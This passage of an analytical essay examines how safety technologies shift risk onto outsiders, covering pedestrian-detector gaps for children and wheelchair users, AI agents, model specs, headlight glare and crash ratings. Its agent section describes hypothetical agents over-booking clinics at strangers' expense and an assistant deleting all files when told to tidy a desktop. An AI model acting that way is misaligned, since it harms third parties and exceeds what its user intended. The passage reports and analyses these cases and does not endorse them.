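Newer detectors don't show a consistent gap either. In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) tested the detector DETR on FACET, a collection of 32,000 general photographs, rather than driving scenes, made for fairness tests. Across the whole collection, DETR did better on people with lighter skin. When the researchers kept only photographs in which everyone had the same skin tone, it did better on darker skin by most measures. In a driving simulator, where they could hold the scene constant, skin tone made little difference. *Person-Centric Annotations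 of LAION-400M*, a 2025 audit of image data, reports that the detector YOLO11 found people with darker skin slightly more often in FACET.

Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026), in *WIDER-FAIR*, found that face detection performed notably worse on the faces of Black people. This doesn't imply a similar gap in pedestrian detection, because a face is mostly skin, while a pedestrian seen from a car is mostly clothing.

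The evidence doesn't support a general claim that detectors miss dark-skinned pedestrians more often than light-skinned ones. A gap could still exist in a particular company's software or on unlit streets, where researchers have tested very few dark-skinned people. The higher death rate of Black pedestrians isn't evidence of such a gap, because humans were driving in nearly all of those crashes.

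### Children are harder to find

The gap for children is much larger and more consistent. Li and colleagues found that the miss rate averaged 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults, and all eight detectors did significantly worse on children. The gap widened from 22.45 points by day to 25.48 at night. Only 591 of the labeled pedestrians were children, compared with 19,524 adults, but the gap barely changed when the researchers randomly discarded up to four fifths of the adults.

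Detectors probably miss children more often because children look smaller in the image. The pedestrians the detectors missed tended to have small bounding boxes, as children do. In the simulator, Pathiraja and colleagues found that DETR did worse on child-sized figures overall but not on those close to the car. That is reassuring for slow streets, but at higher speeds a car has to detect a child from farther away. A car that can stop within 15 meters from 25 miles an hour needs about 33 meters from 40.

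More accurate detectors have not removed the problem. Faster R-CNN, one of the best in Li's tests, missed about 5 percent of adults and 26 percent of children.

The average gap in detection between women and men was only 1.19 points, though the first version of the study put it at 3.5 points at night. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors were more likely to miss people of every age when they were viewed from the side, which is the usual view of someone crossing in front of a car.

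These results support part of premise 4, since a neutral braking rule can protect children less than adults. They don't support the part about wealth, because a rich family's child is as small as a poor family's. Money matters only indirectly, by affecting how often a child has to walk along or across a busy road.

### People missing from the data

Researchers can calculate a miss rate for a group only if someone has labeled its members, and hardly anyone has labeled wheelchair users. In a 2022 brief for the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund, Ian Moura warned that the data used to train and test self-driving cars include too few disabled people. If a test set includes no wheelchair users, failing to detect them doesn't lower a detector's score.

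Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau report in *PMMA* (2026) that well-known driving datasets, including Waymo's public one, don't distinguish people with mobility aids from other pedestrians. They knew of no public collection of real outdoor images covering wheelchairs, walkers and canes, so they made one with more than 28,000 images. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction*, a 2025 study of traffic lights, describes an earlier collection of more than 17,000 images, all of indoor places such as hospitals.

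The new collection also has limits. It shows graduate students using borrowed equipment in a Montreal parking lot, recorded by a camera on a four-meter pole rather than on a car. The best of seven detectors scored 49.5 out of 100, but the score also penalizes confusing one kind of user with another. A car has to detect someone with a walker in order to brake, but it can brake correctly even if its software labels the walker a cane.

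A car has to predict where a wheelchair will go as well as recognize it. Jutta Treviranus, a researcher on inclusive design in Toronto, described showing experimental driving systems a friend who pushes her wheelchair backward with her feet. The systems drove on, and after training on more images of wheelchairs, they did so with greater confidence, perhaps because most wheelchairs move forward. DREDF's *A wheelchair user crossed the street* mentions other "modeling and anecdotes" of vehicles speeding up toward wheelchair users. Such stories show that more data about typical wheelchair users may not help an atypical one, though they can't establish how common the problem is.

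### Braking in the dark

Many ordinary cars have automatic emergency braking, which uses a detector to stop the car when the driver doesn't. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* reports that systems designed to recognize pedestrians reduce pedestrian crashes by 27 percent overall but have a negligible effect on dark roads. An earlier IIHS analysis, described in RevZilla's *Reflective gear may confuse emergency braking driver aids*, compared vehicles with and without the system and found no difference in their odds of a pedestrian crash at night where there was no artificial light.

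A detector that helps mainly in daylight could affect racial groups unequally even if it works equally well on every skin tone. Black and Native victims are more likely than White ones to have died in the dark, so the detector would prevent a smaller share of their deaths. Better street lighting might reduce this difference more than retraining the detector.

Reflective clothing can make pedestrians harder for cars to detect. IIHS researchers drove a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester at night toward a pedestrian dummy in various outfits. The Honda and the Mazda hit the dummy in most runs, and reflective strips generally didn't help. The Subaru avoided it in all but one. IIHS president David Harkey called it "untenable" that clothing meant to protect pedestrians, cyclists and road workers could make them harder for the cars to recognize. Someone repairing a highway at night may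 be required to wear such clothing, so a rule meant to help drivers see workers could make their cars less likely to detect them. The Subaru's result suggests that existing technology can avoid this problem.

Other sensors could reduce some of these gaps. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and needs no daylight, and thermal cameras record heat. Neither should depend much on skin tone, but published tests of skin-tone gaps seem to have used only ordinary cameras. A child is still a smaller target for a laser. Unbalanced training data can also make detectors that combine thermal and ordinary images perform poorly in new conditions, according to earlier work cited in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

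### From a missed pedestrian to a collision

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector misses 5 percent of one group and 8 percent of another. If a car encounters 1,000 people from each group, it misses 50 from the first and 80 from the second. If the second group walks more on busy roads and the car encounters 2,000 of its members, it misses 160 of them. If the detector missed 5 percent of both groups, the car would still miss 100 people from the second group and 50 from the first. A company could therefore truthfully report equal miss rates while its cars missed twice as many people from one group.

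The figures above come from tests on single photographs, but a car's camera takes many pictures a second, so one miss does not necessarily cause a collision. If each picture were an independent chance to detect the person, a detector with an 8 percent miss rate would miss someone three times in a row about once in 2,000 encounters, and one with a 5 percent miss rate about once in 8,000. The extra pictures would make repeated misses much rarer for both groups, but would also widen the ratio between the groups' miss rates from 1.6 to about 4.

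A child who is hard to detect in one picture is probably hard to detect in the next, taken a fraction of a second later. An 8 percent miss rate could mean that the detector misses each person in 8 percent of the pictures, which would be nearly harmless, or that it misses the same 8 percent of people in every picture, which would be terrible. Tests on single photographs can't distinguish between these cases.

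If a camera misses a pedestrian, lidar or radar may still detect them, the driver of an ordinary car may brake, or the pedestrian may step back. But software can also detect a pedestrian and still fail to protect them. Pathiraja and colleagues recount that Uber's car classified Elaine Herzberg as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle, and predicted a different path each time.

Yoldas and colleagues tested a later step, the decision to stop. Some researchers want general-purpose language models to help drive cars, so the team gave four such models written descriptions of 3,157 scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross, varying only the description of the pedestrian. Qwen-3, a small open model, stopped for 92 percent of pedestrians when the description gave no gender, 61 percent of those described as female and 10 percent of those described as paralysed. The word "paralysed"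 may have made it seem less likely that the person was about to walk. The larger GPT-4o nearly always stopped, with differences of around half a percentage point.

With photographs, the differences had no consistent direction. The model Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7 percent of the people it classed as having the fairest skin and none of those it classed as having the darkest. SPHINX stopped for 20 percent of the people it classed as Black and 10 percent of those it classed as White. Models that stop so rarely for people trying to cross shouldn't be driving at all, so these figures are weak evidence about real cars. But the test does show that detecting pedestrians equally well doesn't guarantee treating them equally.

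The effect of a detection gap on premise 2 depends on whether the detector backs up a human driver or replaces one. Automatic braking is a backup. If it works for adults but not for children, adults gain and children are no worse off, unless drivers rely on it and pay less attention. A driverless car has no human driver, so if its software is worse than a human at noticing wheelchair users, it exposes them to new danger even while it makes the street safer for most people. Waymo's large reduction in pedestrian injuries is good evidence about pedestrians as a whole, but it can't rule out increased danger for a small group.

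### Which equality to demand

The usual fairness measure for detectors is the difference between two groups' miss rates, with zero being perfectly fair. This can be misleading because it doesn't reflect how many people a detector misses overall. In Li's results, a detector called CSP had the smallest gap between children and adults, about 13 points, but missed half of the children. Faster R-CNN had a gap of about 21 points but missed only about a quarter of the children. A regulator that compared only the gaps would pick CSP, even though it missed about twice as many children.

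It could instead set a maximum miss rate for every group, or choose the detector that causes the least total harm. In an invented case, three detectors each encounter 9,000 adults and 1,000 children.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% (360) | 12% (120) | 480 |
| B | 8% (720) | 8% (80) | 800 |
| C | 5% (450) | 9% (90) | 540 |

Detector A misses the fewest people, but only detector B misses every group at the same rate. B misses 40 fewer children than A but 360 more adults, a large loss of safety in exchange for equality. If no group's miss rate may exceed 10 percent, A is ruled out, and C is the better of the remaining two.

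But fewer misses don't necessarily mean less harm. If a missed child were five times as likely to die as a missed adult, each missed child would count as five missed adults. The totals would then be 960 for A, 1,120 for B and 900 for C, so C would do the least harm. To minimize harm, a company has to know what happens after a miss, which photograph tests don't measure.

The best of these standards seems to be setting a maximum miss rate for every group, then minimizing total harm within that limit. It doesn't reward a company for missing more adults, and it prevents gains for a large group from hiding danger to a small one. But someone has to set the maximum and decide which groups count, and the standard wouldn't help wheelchair users until test sets included them. It also doesn't account for differences in exposure. A group that has to cross more dangerous roads might reasonably ask for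 a lower miss rate than everyone else.

Engineers can also compensate for a detection gap by treating people differently once the car has detected them. *VLM-VPI* (2026) describes driving software that estimates a pedestrian's age and widens its safety margin by 40 percent for children and 20 percent for older people. In simulation, switching from a uniform margin to these wider ones reduced near-collisions with children from 10 to 4 and with older people from 11 to 5. Few people would object to this unequal treatment, since it gives more protection to those who need it. The software can't widen its margin for a child it hasn't detected, but driving slowly past a school protects that child too and delays the passengers by a few seconds.

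## AI systems that serve whoever pays

AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks online by themselves, can make strangers worse off just as self-driving cars can. Suppose a man asks his agent to get him the earliest possible appointment with a skin specialist. The agent books a slot at each of eight clinics, keeps checking for cancellations, and drops seven of the bookings the night before. The man gets his early appointment, but some of the seven slots go unused, and people who phoned the clinics that week have to wait longer. His instruction was as neutral as "keep the passengers safe," and the agent did exactly what he asked.

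If the agent had booked a dentist by mistake, it would have harmed the man himself. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of the company's public rules for its models, gives another example, in which an assistant responds to "clean up my desktop" by deleting all the files. Korinek and Balwit would call this a failure of direct alignment, because the system didn't do what its operator wanted. (They use "operator" for whoever creates and controls the system, roughly the principal.) Such a failure can occur when the operator works out what she wants, when she conveys it to the system, or when the system turns it into actions.

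In one example, a developer leaves race out of the data for a program that screens résumés because he wants its choices to be unbiased, but the program still infers race from names, addresses and schools. In another, a developer builds a program to keep people engaged on a social network, learns that it is sharply increasing political polarization, and changes nothing.

Both programs harm people other than their developers. The first doesn't do what its developer wanted, so he has a reason to fix it. The second is directly aligned because it does what its developer asked, but it is not socially aligned because it gives no weight to the other people it affects. Software that followed its developers' intentions more closely would help the rejected job applicants but would not reduce the polarization.

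### Why markets favor the customer

In economics, an externality is an effect on people who didn't agree to it and aren't compensated for it. Korinek and Balwit point out that under direct alignment, a system takes account of externalities only as far as its operator cares about other people. The agent at the clinics is like the egoistic planner that left the cyclist's risk out of its formula.

A company that sells agents has to work on direct alignment, because customers will cancel their subscriptions if the agent keeps booking dentists they don't want. It has much less reason to work on social alignment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that booking eight clinics saves a customer a wait worth $40 to him and costs 200 other patients 30 cents each, or $60 in total. He would gladly pay for this feature. None of the 200 will find out why they waited, and few would complain about 30 cents if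 they did. Removing the feature would protect them, but they aren't the developer's customers, and the developer might lose the customer who wants it. In this example, each use leaves people $20 worse off overall, and neither the developer nor the customer has a reason to stop it.

Gabriel and Keeling (2024), in a chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, warn that developers may put users ahead of non-users, especially when the harm is spread thinly across many people. Korinek and Balwit add that operators may not know about the harm, since they have little incentive to look for it.

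However, social alignment doesn't require a system to avoid every externality. When one company's AI helps it win customers from another, the second company loses money without agreeing to it. Korinek and Balwit still count the system as socially aligned if it obeys the law and consumers benefit, because society accepts competition. A system fails their test if people broadly agree that it should have chosen differently. If people agree that option A is better than both B and C but disagree about whether B or C is worse, the test rules out neither when the system has to choose between B and C.

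This makes the standard easier to meet than it sounds. Social alignment works best for conduct that most people already condemn, and nearly everyone would agree that the agent shouldn't get an appointment by pretending that the man is dying. People might well disagree about the eight bookings, since the clinics allow cancellations, and in that case social alignment gives no answer.

### Loyal to the user or to the maker

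Gabriel and Keeling describe alignment as a relationship among the assistant, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favors one of them at another's expense. They want assistants to be "loyal but not too loyal." An assistant that is too loyal might let its user dominate other people or burden them with the consequences of what it does for him. But they also count it as misalignment if an assistant restricts its user too much for the sake of a collective goal.

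Gabriel and Keeling would define "disproportionately" through principles that people reach by a fair public process, and they don't think adding up gains and losses is always the right method. For example, a person may have a right to privacy even if revealing her secret would help an assistant's user more than it would harm her. They also don't demand strict impartiality, because the idea of a personal assistant already implies some partiality toward its user.

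Other writers have worried that assistants aren't loyal enough to their users. In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) discuss products such as Siri and Alexa, which seem to act for the user but may steer purchases toward a particular seller or collect data for the company that made them. They argue that an assistant should avoid conflicts of interest, disclose any that remain and put its user first, as a doctor or lawyer must. They suggest it could be even more loyal than a human professional because it presumably has no salary or pride of its own to protect.

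A perfectly loyal assistant could harm other people. Aguirre and colleagues discuss an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a man has promised the same evening to his wife, for their anniversary, and to a visiting secretary-general. His assistant delays the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues reply that true loyalty means acting on the user's values, including his consideration for others.

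That works if the user is considerate. Aguirre and colleagues concede that people with bad aims would use loyal assistants to pursue them, and they suggest legal limits and a minimum weight for other people's interests. Of these, the minimum weight would protect the secretary-general from an inconsiderate user, and it would do so by limiting the assistant's loyalty.

An AI assistant that serves whoever pays may favor a paying user over strangers, and an advertiser over a user who doesn't pay. Companies that offer free products often earn their money from advertising and personal data, as Aguirre and colleagues note. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in the free and cheapest versions of ChatGPT, and promised that they would not influence the answers. A user can't easily check this promise, because she never sees what the assistant would have recommended without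 the advertiser.

### A market run by unequal agents

In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set up a second-hand market for 69 of its employees in San Francisco and let AI agents do all the bargaining (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the company's chat system without checking with anyone.

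Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The participants didn't know about this difference. One of the all-Opus versions was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people brought in the goods.

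For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was about $20, so the stronger model was worth roughly 12 to 13 percent of the price to whichever side had it. In one case, the same person sold the same broken folding bicycle to the same buyer for $38 with Haiku and $65 with Opus. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku.

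Suppose the owner of the bicycle would have accepted $30 and the buyer would have paid up to $80. Any price in between leaves both better off, with $50 of benefit to divide. At $38, the buyer gets $42 of it and the seller gets $8. At $65, the buyer gets $15 and the seller gets $35. When the stronger agent raises the price from $38 to $65, the seller's extra $27 comes entirely from the buyer. Both people are still better off than with no deal, so whether this counts as a transfer depends on the baseline, as it did for self-driving cars.

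Comparing average prices exaggerates the gap. Opus agents sold to Haiku agents for an average of $24.18 and to other Opus agents for $18.63. The $5.55 difference is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model, probably because the two groups of deals involved different goods. The estimates of $2.68 and $2.45 compare prices for the same items, but even they could overstate Opus's bargaining advantage if it was also better at finding keen buyers and cheap sellers.

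People with the weaker agent seem not to have noticed. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results, without knowing which model had produced them. A split like that could easily occur by chance.

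Anthropic finds this uncomfortable because people who don't know they are losing can't complain or switch to a better agent. A less worrying explanation is that a few dollars on a used lamp may not matter to someone who works at an AI company, and that people may care more about which things they got than about the price. The same percentage of a month's rent would be harder to overlook.

The participants also couldn't make up for a weak model by telling it to bargain harder. Agents with aggressive instructions didn't sell significantly more often or pay significantly less. They also didn't get significantly better selling prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher prices their owners had asked for. This may not hold everywhere, since Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that people's instructions did affect how well their agents performed. The advantage of larger models has more support,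 as Anthropic notes that Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions about model size and negotiation.

Anthropic sells both models, so it has some interest in showing that the more expensive one bargains better. But it assigned them at random and published its statistical methods, which makes the price difference fairly convincing for a small, friendly market. Random assignment also means that nobody got Opus by paying for it, so the experiment has no bearing on premise 3.

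### Who gets the stronger agent

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) ask in *Agentic Inequality* what will happen when people have to pay for agents. They distinguish between whether a person can get and use an agent at all, how good the agent is, and how many the person can run at once. They think agents differ from earlier technologies partly because agents compete with each other directly. A better word processor might help someone write a better letter, but an agent can also negotiate with other people's agents on her behalf.

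Access to a basic agent can spread quickly. In January 2025 OpenAI offered its first web-browsing agent, Operator, to American subscribers paying $200 a month. By that summer, subscribers paying $20 could use its successor. Sharp and colleagues expect basic agents to become widely available but access to the most valuable uses to remain unequal, because companies can charge extra for better planning, more reliable work, more tools or more agents. Their argument is mostly a forecast, and they say researchers have hardly measured the effects yet. They suggest tracking how agent use varies with income and how far free agents lag behind premium ones.

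The Project Deal prices give a rough idea of who would find a better agent worth paying for. If the stronger model gains about $2.50 a deal, a $20 monthly subscription pays for itself after eight deals, so it would make sense for someone who regularly sells furniture but not for someone who sells an old bicycle once a year. If the advantage stayed at 12 percent for expensive goods, it would be worth $1,200 on a $10,000 used car, enough to cover five years of fees. Nobody seems to have tested whether the advantage holds at higher prices. Either way, a car dealer would have more reason to pay for the best agent than any of the customers, since the dealer bargains every day.

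Agents could also reduce inequality. Sharp and colleagues point out that an agent can fill in forms and claim benefits, which would help poorer people most because such paperwork burdens them most. A rich person can already hire an accountant. But poorer people would also suffer most when an agent made a mistake or the service broke down, because they would have fewer other sources of help.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) likewise treats losses to better-equipped agents as a real concern but leaves open whether they are worse than existing inequalities. An agent that compares prices across many shops could weaken the great power online platforms have over their users. Agents might also carry credentials so that each dealt only with others of similar ability. That would prevent lopsided bargaining, but it might keep people with weak agents away from the sellers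 with the best goods.

### What developers' rules require toward other people

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each published rules for how their models should behave. Such rules follow the approach Korinek and Balwit recommend, imposing norms directly on AI systems as well as on the people who operate them. In their lending example, bias was hard to prove when loan officers made each decision individually, but an algorithm that makes all the decisions is easier to test for bias. A norm built into the system also applies to customers who would otherwise ignore it.

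OpenAI published a new version of its rules for models on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version has five values. OpenAI calls one of them, faithfulness to human intent, the foundation, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Two of the others extend to people who aren't giving the instructions. Minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to "the circumstances of those affected" and following relevant social norms.

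A model that took these values seriously might not book appointments at eight clinics for a user who needs only one. The wasted slots are foreseeable, and most people think it is rude to hold an appointment they don't intend to keep. But the model could also reason that clinics allow cancellations and that its user is worried about a mole. The values establish what a model should consider, but not how much a stranger's longer wait should count against a user's shorter one.

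The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a related criticism in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). He objects that many of the new examples meant to show how the rules apply have obvious answers for several reasons at once, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The rules also describe intended behavior, which current models don't always follow. OpenAI concedes that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec," as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

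*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why OpenAI avoids the other extreme, which is training its models to judge instructions by the company's own view of what is good for society. Korinek and Balwit's work supplies a good reason for this restraint. They warn that someone who sincerely acts for everyone becomes a dictator if he is wrong about what everyone wants and no democratic process can correct him. A company whose models refused whatever it considered bad for society would have that kind of power over a great many people.

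In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to be honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation, without representing that party's interests. It also compares Claude to a contractor who builds what the client wants but won't violate the safety codes that protect other people. Under these rules, an Opus agent could sell the bicycle for $65 as long as it didn't lie about the brakes. It would have no duty to warn the buyer that her agent was a poor negotiator.

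The contractor comparison fits physical danger well, because safety codes exist and a contractor can look them up. No such code covers how many clinics an agent may book or how hard it may bargain with a weaker agent. In those cases Claude has to judge what a considerate person would do.

Microsoft published a draft of its own code in September 2026. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that it runs to 37 pages and is meant to guide model development from 2027. It focuses mainly on keeping people in control of very capable AI. That matters a great deal if a system might disobey, but it doesn't solve the problem of the clinics, because the man was in full control of his agent and had no reason to stop it.

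### How far the comparison with cars holds

AI agents are most like heavier cars where one side's gain is another's loss. In hiring, an agent that polishes a weak application can win its user a job only if someone else doesn't get it. If every applicant buys the same agent, they have all paid for it and their chances return to what they were, much as nobody gains from a heavier car once everyone drives one. But an agent that finds a vacancy nobody else had applied for helps its user and the employer without taking a job from anyone.

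Lawsuits over debt can be just as one-sided. The Pew Charitable Trusts reported in 2020 that nearly all the companies suing over debts had lawyers, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the people they sued. Where data were available, more than 70 percent of cases ended in a default judgment, usually because the defendant never responded. If agents make it cheaper to sue, companies may bring more cases that nobody answers. But a free agent that helped defendants respond on time could benefit them more than a premium agent would benefit companies that already win by default. The result depends on who gets agents first and for which tasks.

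A bad bargain also differs from a car crash in important ways. The buyer of the bicycle could have walked away, while a pedestrian can't refuse a collision, and overpaying by $27 is much less serious than a broken leg. Society lets people bargain for their own advantage but doesn't let them run each other over. The right to refuse protects a buyer less, though, if she doesn't know that her agent is weak or if she needs what is on offer, such as a flat. It doesn't protect the patients waiting for a clinic at all, because they never took part in the deal, which puts them in much the same position as the woman crossing the street.

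The comparison also fails where using a system benefits other people. If an agent gets a tenant's landlord to repair the boiler, the whole building gets heat. Korinek and Balwit mention AI that helps with scientific discoveries, which may be worth far more to society than to the developer. If the strongest system is also free, premise 3 fails too, provided that no advertiser is paying for the system to serve the advertiser's interests.

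Nearly everyone in a market both buys and sells, but this doesn't even out the unfairness, because a person with a strong agent has it in both roles. In Project Deal, Opus helped its user whether she was selling or buying. An agent could represent its user in every transaction, whereas a car protects its owner only while she is in it, so the gap between people with strong and weak agents could be more systematic than the gap between drivers and pedestrians.

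### Lawyers, doctors and the case for loyalty

People already accept that lawyers and doctors put their clients first. Aguirre and colleagues argue that loyalty also makes an assistant more useful, because people will share private information with it only if they trust it to act for them. A seller, for example, would be unwise to tell an agent their lowest acceptable price if it might side with the buyer.

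This is a stronger defense than the similar argument for occupant priority, because bargaining and lawsuits are contests in which each side is supposed to have a representative. Even so, professional loyalty has limits that a client can't pay to remove. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, forbid a lawyer to lie to anyone about an important fact, such as whether a car's brakes work. What her client would settle for generally doesn't count as such a fact, so she can bluff about it. She may also break confidentiality to prevent a death or serious injury.

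Doctors face similar limits. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens another person must take reasonable care to protect that person. A transplant surgeon can argue for her patient, but she can't simply move him ahead of a sicker one on the liver waiting list, because a national system sets the order. When a resource is scarce, common rules decide who gets it, and the doctor serves her patient within those rules.

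Each developer of AI agents now writes most of these limits for its own models. A customer who dislikes them can switch to another company or download a model whose restrictions he can remove. A lawyer's client can't avoid the limits by switching lawyers, because every lawyer in the state must follow the same rules. The defense also assumes that the other side has a competent representative, which legal systems often fail to provide. Sharp and colleagues observe that societies already tolerate large differences in access to legal advice, but they ask whether agents should have to meet a stricter standard because they act on their own and at a much larger scale.

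Scale matters in the clinic case. An assistant who had to phone each clinic would probably stop after two or three, which used to keep the problem small. If 100 patients have agents that book eight slots each, they hold 800 slots for 100 visits until the night before. The clinics look full, new patients give up, and even some of the 100 can't get an early appointment because other people's agents are holding it. Each agent has served its user loyally, but that user may be worse off than if every agent had been limited to one booking.

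## Rules that count the people outside

A limit of one booking per patient would make nearly everyone at those clinics better off, including the people with agents. Most safety policies are harder to judge, and five questions help show who a policy leaves out.

1. Whose harm does anyone measure?
2. Whose risk rises?
3. Who can become a user, and at what price?
4. Does the burden fall on the same groups each time?
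5. Is there a design that protects both users and people outside?

Questions 2 to 4 correspond to premises 2 to 4. Question 1 matters because people can easily mistake an unmeasured harm for no harm. Question 5 matters because a risk transfer may be avoidable, as the smart airbag showed.

### Bright headlights

Headlights have to light the road without dazzling anyone else. U.S. headlights have become much better at lighting the road since 2016, when IIHS began rating them, although the federal brightness limits date from 1997.

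*Headlight glare in police-reported crash data* (Brumbelow, 2025) explains that the federal standard tests a lamp mounted on a laboratory fixture. TRL's *Glare from vehicle lighting on UK roads* (2025) reports that British rules also measure light at points defined from the lamp, not from the eyes of the person facing it. IIHS instead tests the whole car on a track and marks it down for glare. Crash records reveal even less about who causes glare. Police record the car of a driver with weak headlights who hits a tree, but if she hits the tree because an oncoming car dazzled her, that car drives on and nobody learns what model it was.

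Better headlights lower the risk to pedestrians as well as drivers. IIHS's *Headlight complaints abound, but glare-related crashes haven’t increased* (2025) reports that cars with good visibility ratings have 23 percent fewer pedestrian crashes and 19 percent fewer single-vehicle crashes at night than cars with poor ones. Glare raises the risk to other drivers, but apparently not by much. Brumbelow, an IIHS engineer, examined 6.4 million nighttime crashes in 11 states and found that police had cited glare in only one or two of every thousand. He calculates that the true number of glare-related crashes would have to be about 100 times higher for glare to do as much harm as poor visibility. IIHS has a stake in this result, since its ratings encouraged the new headlights, but underreporting on that scale is hard to believe.

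Headlight glare also harms people who drive less because of it. In a survey of 1,850 British drivers for TRL, more than half said that bright headlights had made them drive less at night or stop altogether, or that they would if they could. Crash records don't show this harm, because someone who stays home can't crash. The transport minister Simon Lightwood, quoted in AOP's *Drivers concerned about being dazzled by vehicle headlights* (2025), acknowledged that glare can lead to social isolation.

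Good headlights used to cost extra. On the Hyundai Kona that IIHS tested in 2018, the low beams of the high-end version lit almost 450 feet along the right side of a straight road, while those of the base model lit only 220 feet. A driver with the cheaper lamps would have had to go 25 miles an hour slower to stop in time for an obstacle. In 2020 IIHS began reserving its top award for models with good or acceptable headlights on every version. At least ten manufacturers then improved or dropped their worst lamps, according to IIHS (2020), so a private award made Premise 3 less true of headlights.

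Glare mainly affects older people. Brumbelow matched drivers in glare crashes with drivers in other nighttime crashes and found people in their 70s overrepresented by a factor of about two and people in their 80s by about four. In Florida and New York, the dazzled drivers also tended to have older cars. Those cars' headlights may have been dimmer, which could make oncoming ones seem brighter. The study has no data on income or race.

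Adaptive driving beams already protect both sides. They keep the high beams on but dim the part that would shine at another vehicle. In an IIHS test that Brumbelow describes in *Headlights*, they produced less glare than an SUV's ordinary low beams. The beams dim only around vehicles, so a pedestrian facing the car may still get the full beam, though it also makes her easy to see. European drivers have had them for more than a decade. Bomey (2026) reports in *U.S. moves to modernize headlight standards* that American regulators allowed them in 2022, but under standards so restrictive that most existing systems still can't be sold there.

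Better aim also reduces glare. The share of headlight systems that produced excessive glare in IIHS tests fell from 21 percent in the 2017 model year to 5 percent in 2026. UN rules requiring headlights to level automatically when a car is heavily loaded should take effect in September 2027.

Brighter headlights therefore benefit both drivers and pedestrians, but they shift a small risk onto older drivers, which better design could largely remove. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Moves to Modernize Outdated Vehicle Lighting Standards*, from October 2026, announces a committee to help rewrite the American rules. It will have up to 18 members from lighting and equipment manufacturers, safety organizations, research institutions and engineering associations. The announcement reserves no seat for older drivers, though a safety organization could represent them.

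### Crash ratings

Car buyers have little selfish reason to pay for a softer hood, because it protects people outside the car. A crash rating can give manufacturers a reason to protect those people by making a good score depend on it. From 2009 to 2025, Euro NCAP, Europe's consumer testing program, scored cars in four areas, including the protection of pedestrians and cyclists. The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026* explains that a car needed a minimum score in all four to earn five stars.

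In 2026 Euro NCAP reorganized its tests into four stages, each with its own minimum, and people outside the car no longer have a separate category. Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Vulnerable Road User Impact* (2026) gives them 20 of the 100 points in the crash protection stage. If a strong occupant score can now make up for a weak pedestrian score, the new scheme is more lenient on pedestrian protection than the old one.

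The United States started much later. Streetsblog USA's *Vehicle Safety Standards Don't Protect Pedestrians* (2020) describes GAO pressing NHTSA to adopt pedestrian tests, for which international standards had existed since 2008. The first American results came out on September 18, 2026. Engineers strike the hood and windshield area with child- and adult-sized dummy heads, and the front of the car with dummy legs. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*, 102 models from ten manufacturers passed.

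The American result appears in a separate box marked pass, fail, pending or not submitted, and doesn't affect the star rating, so a truck can fail and keep its five stars. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, expects the box to help buyers make informed choices, but a buyer who cares only about her own family can ignore it. Euro NCAP's approach gives manufacturers a stronger incentive to protect people outside the vehicle.

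Pedestrian scores seem to predict real injuries. In *The Correlation Between Pedestrian Injury Severity in Real-Life Crashes and Euro NCAP*, Strandroth compared cars with one and two stars for pedestrian protection on Swedish roads with speed limits up to 50 kilometers an hour. Pedestrians hit by the two-star cars had a 17 percent lower risk of permanent impairment and a 38 percent lower risk of its more serious forms. In a 2014 follow-up, *Correlation Between Euro NCAP Pedestrian Test Results and Injury Severity*, Strandroth, Sternlund and colleagues found the largest reduction, 80 to 90 percent, in head injuries. For cyclists, only the step from medium-scoring to high-scoring cars made a difference.

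Cars with better scores are probably newer and may differ in other ways, so the front end may not explain all of the benefit. National trends are weaker evidence still. Pastor reports in *Correlation between pedestrian injury severity in real-life crashes and Euro NCAP* that German pedestrian deaths in crashes with cars had fallen 40 percent since 2001, but that researchers were still investigating why.

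### Standards for the front end

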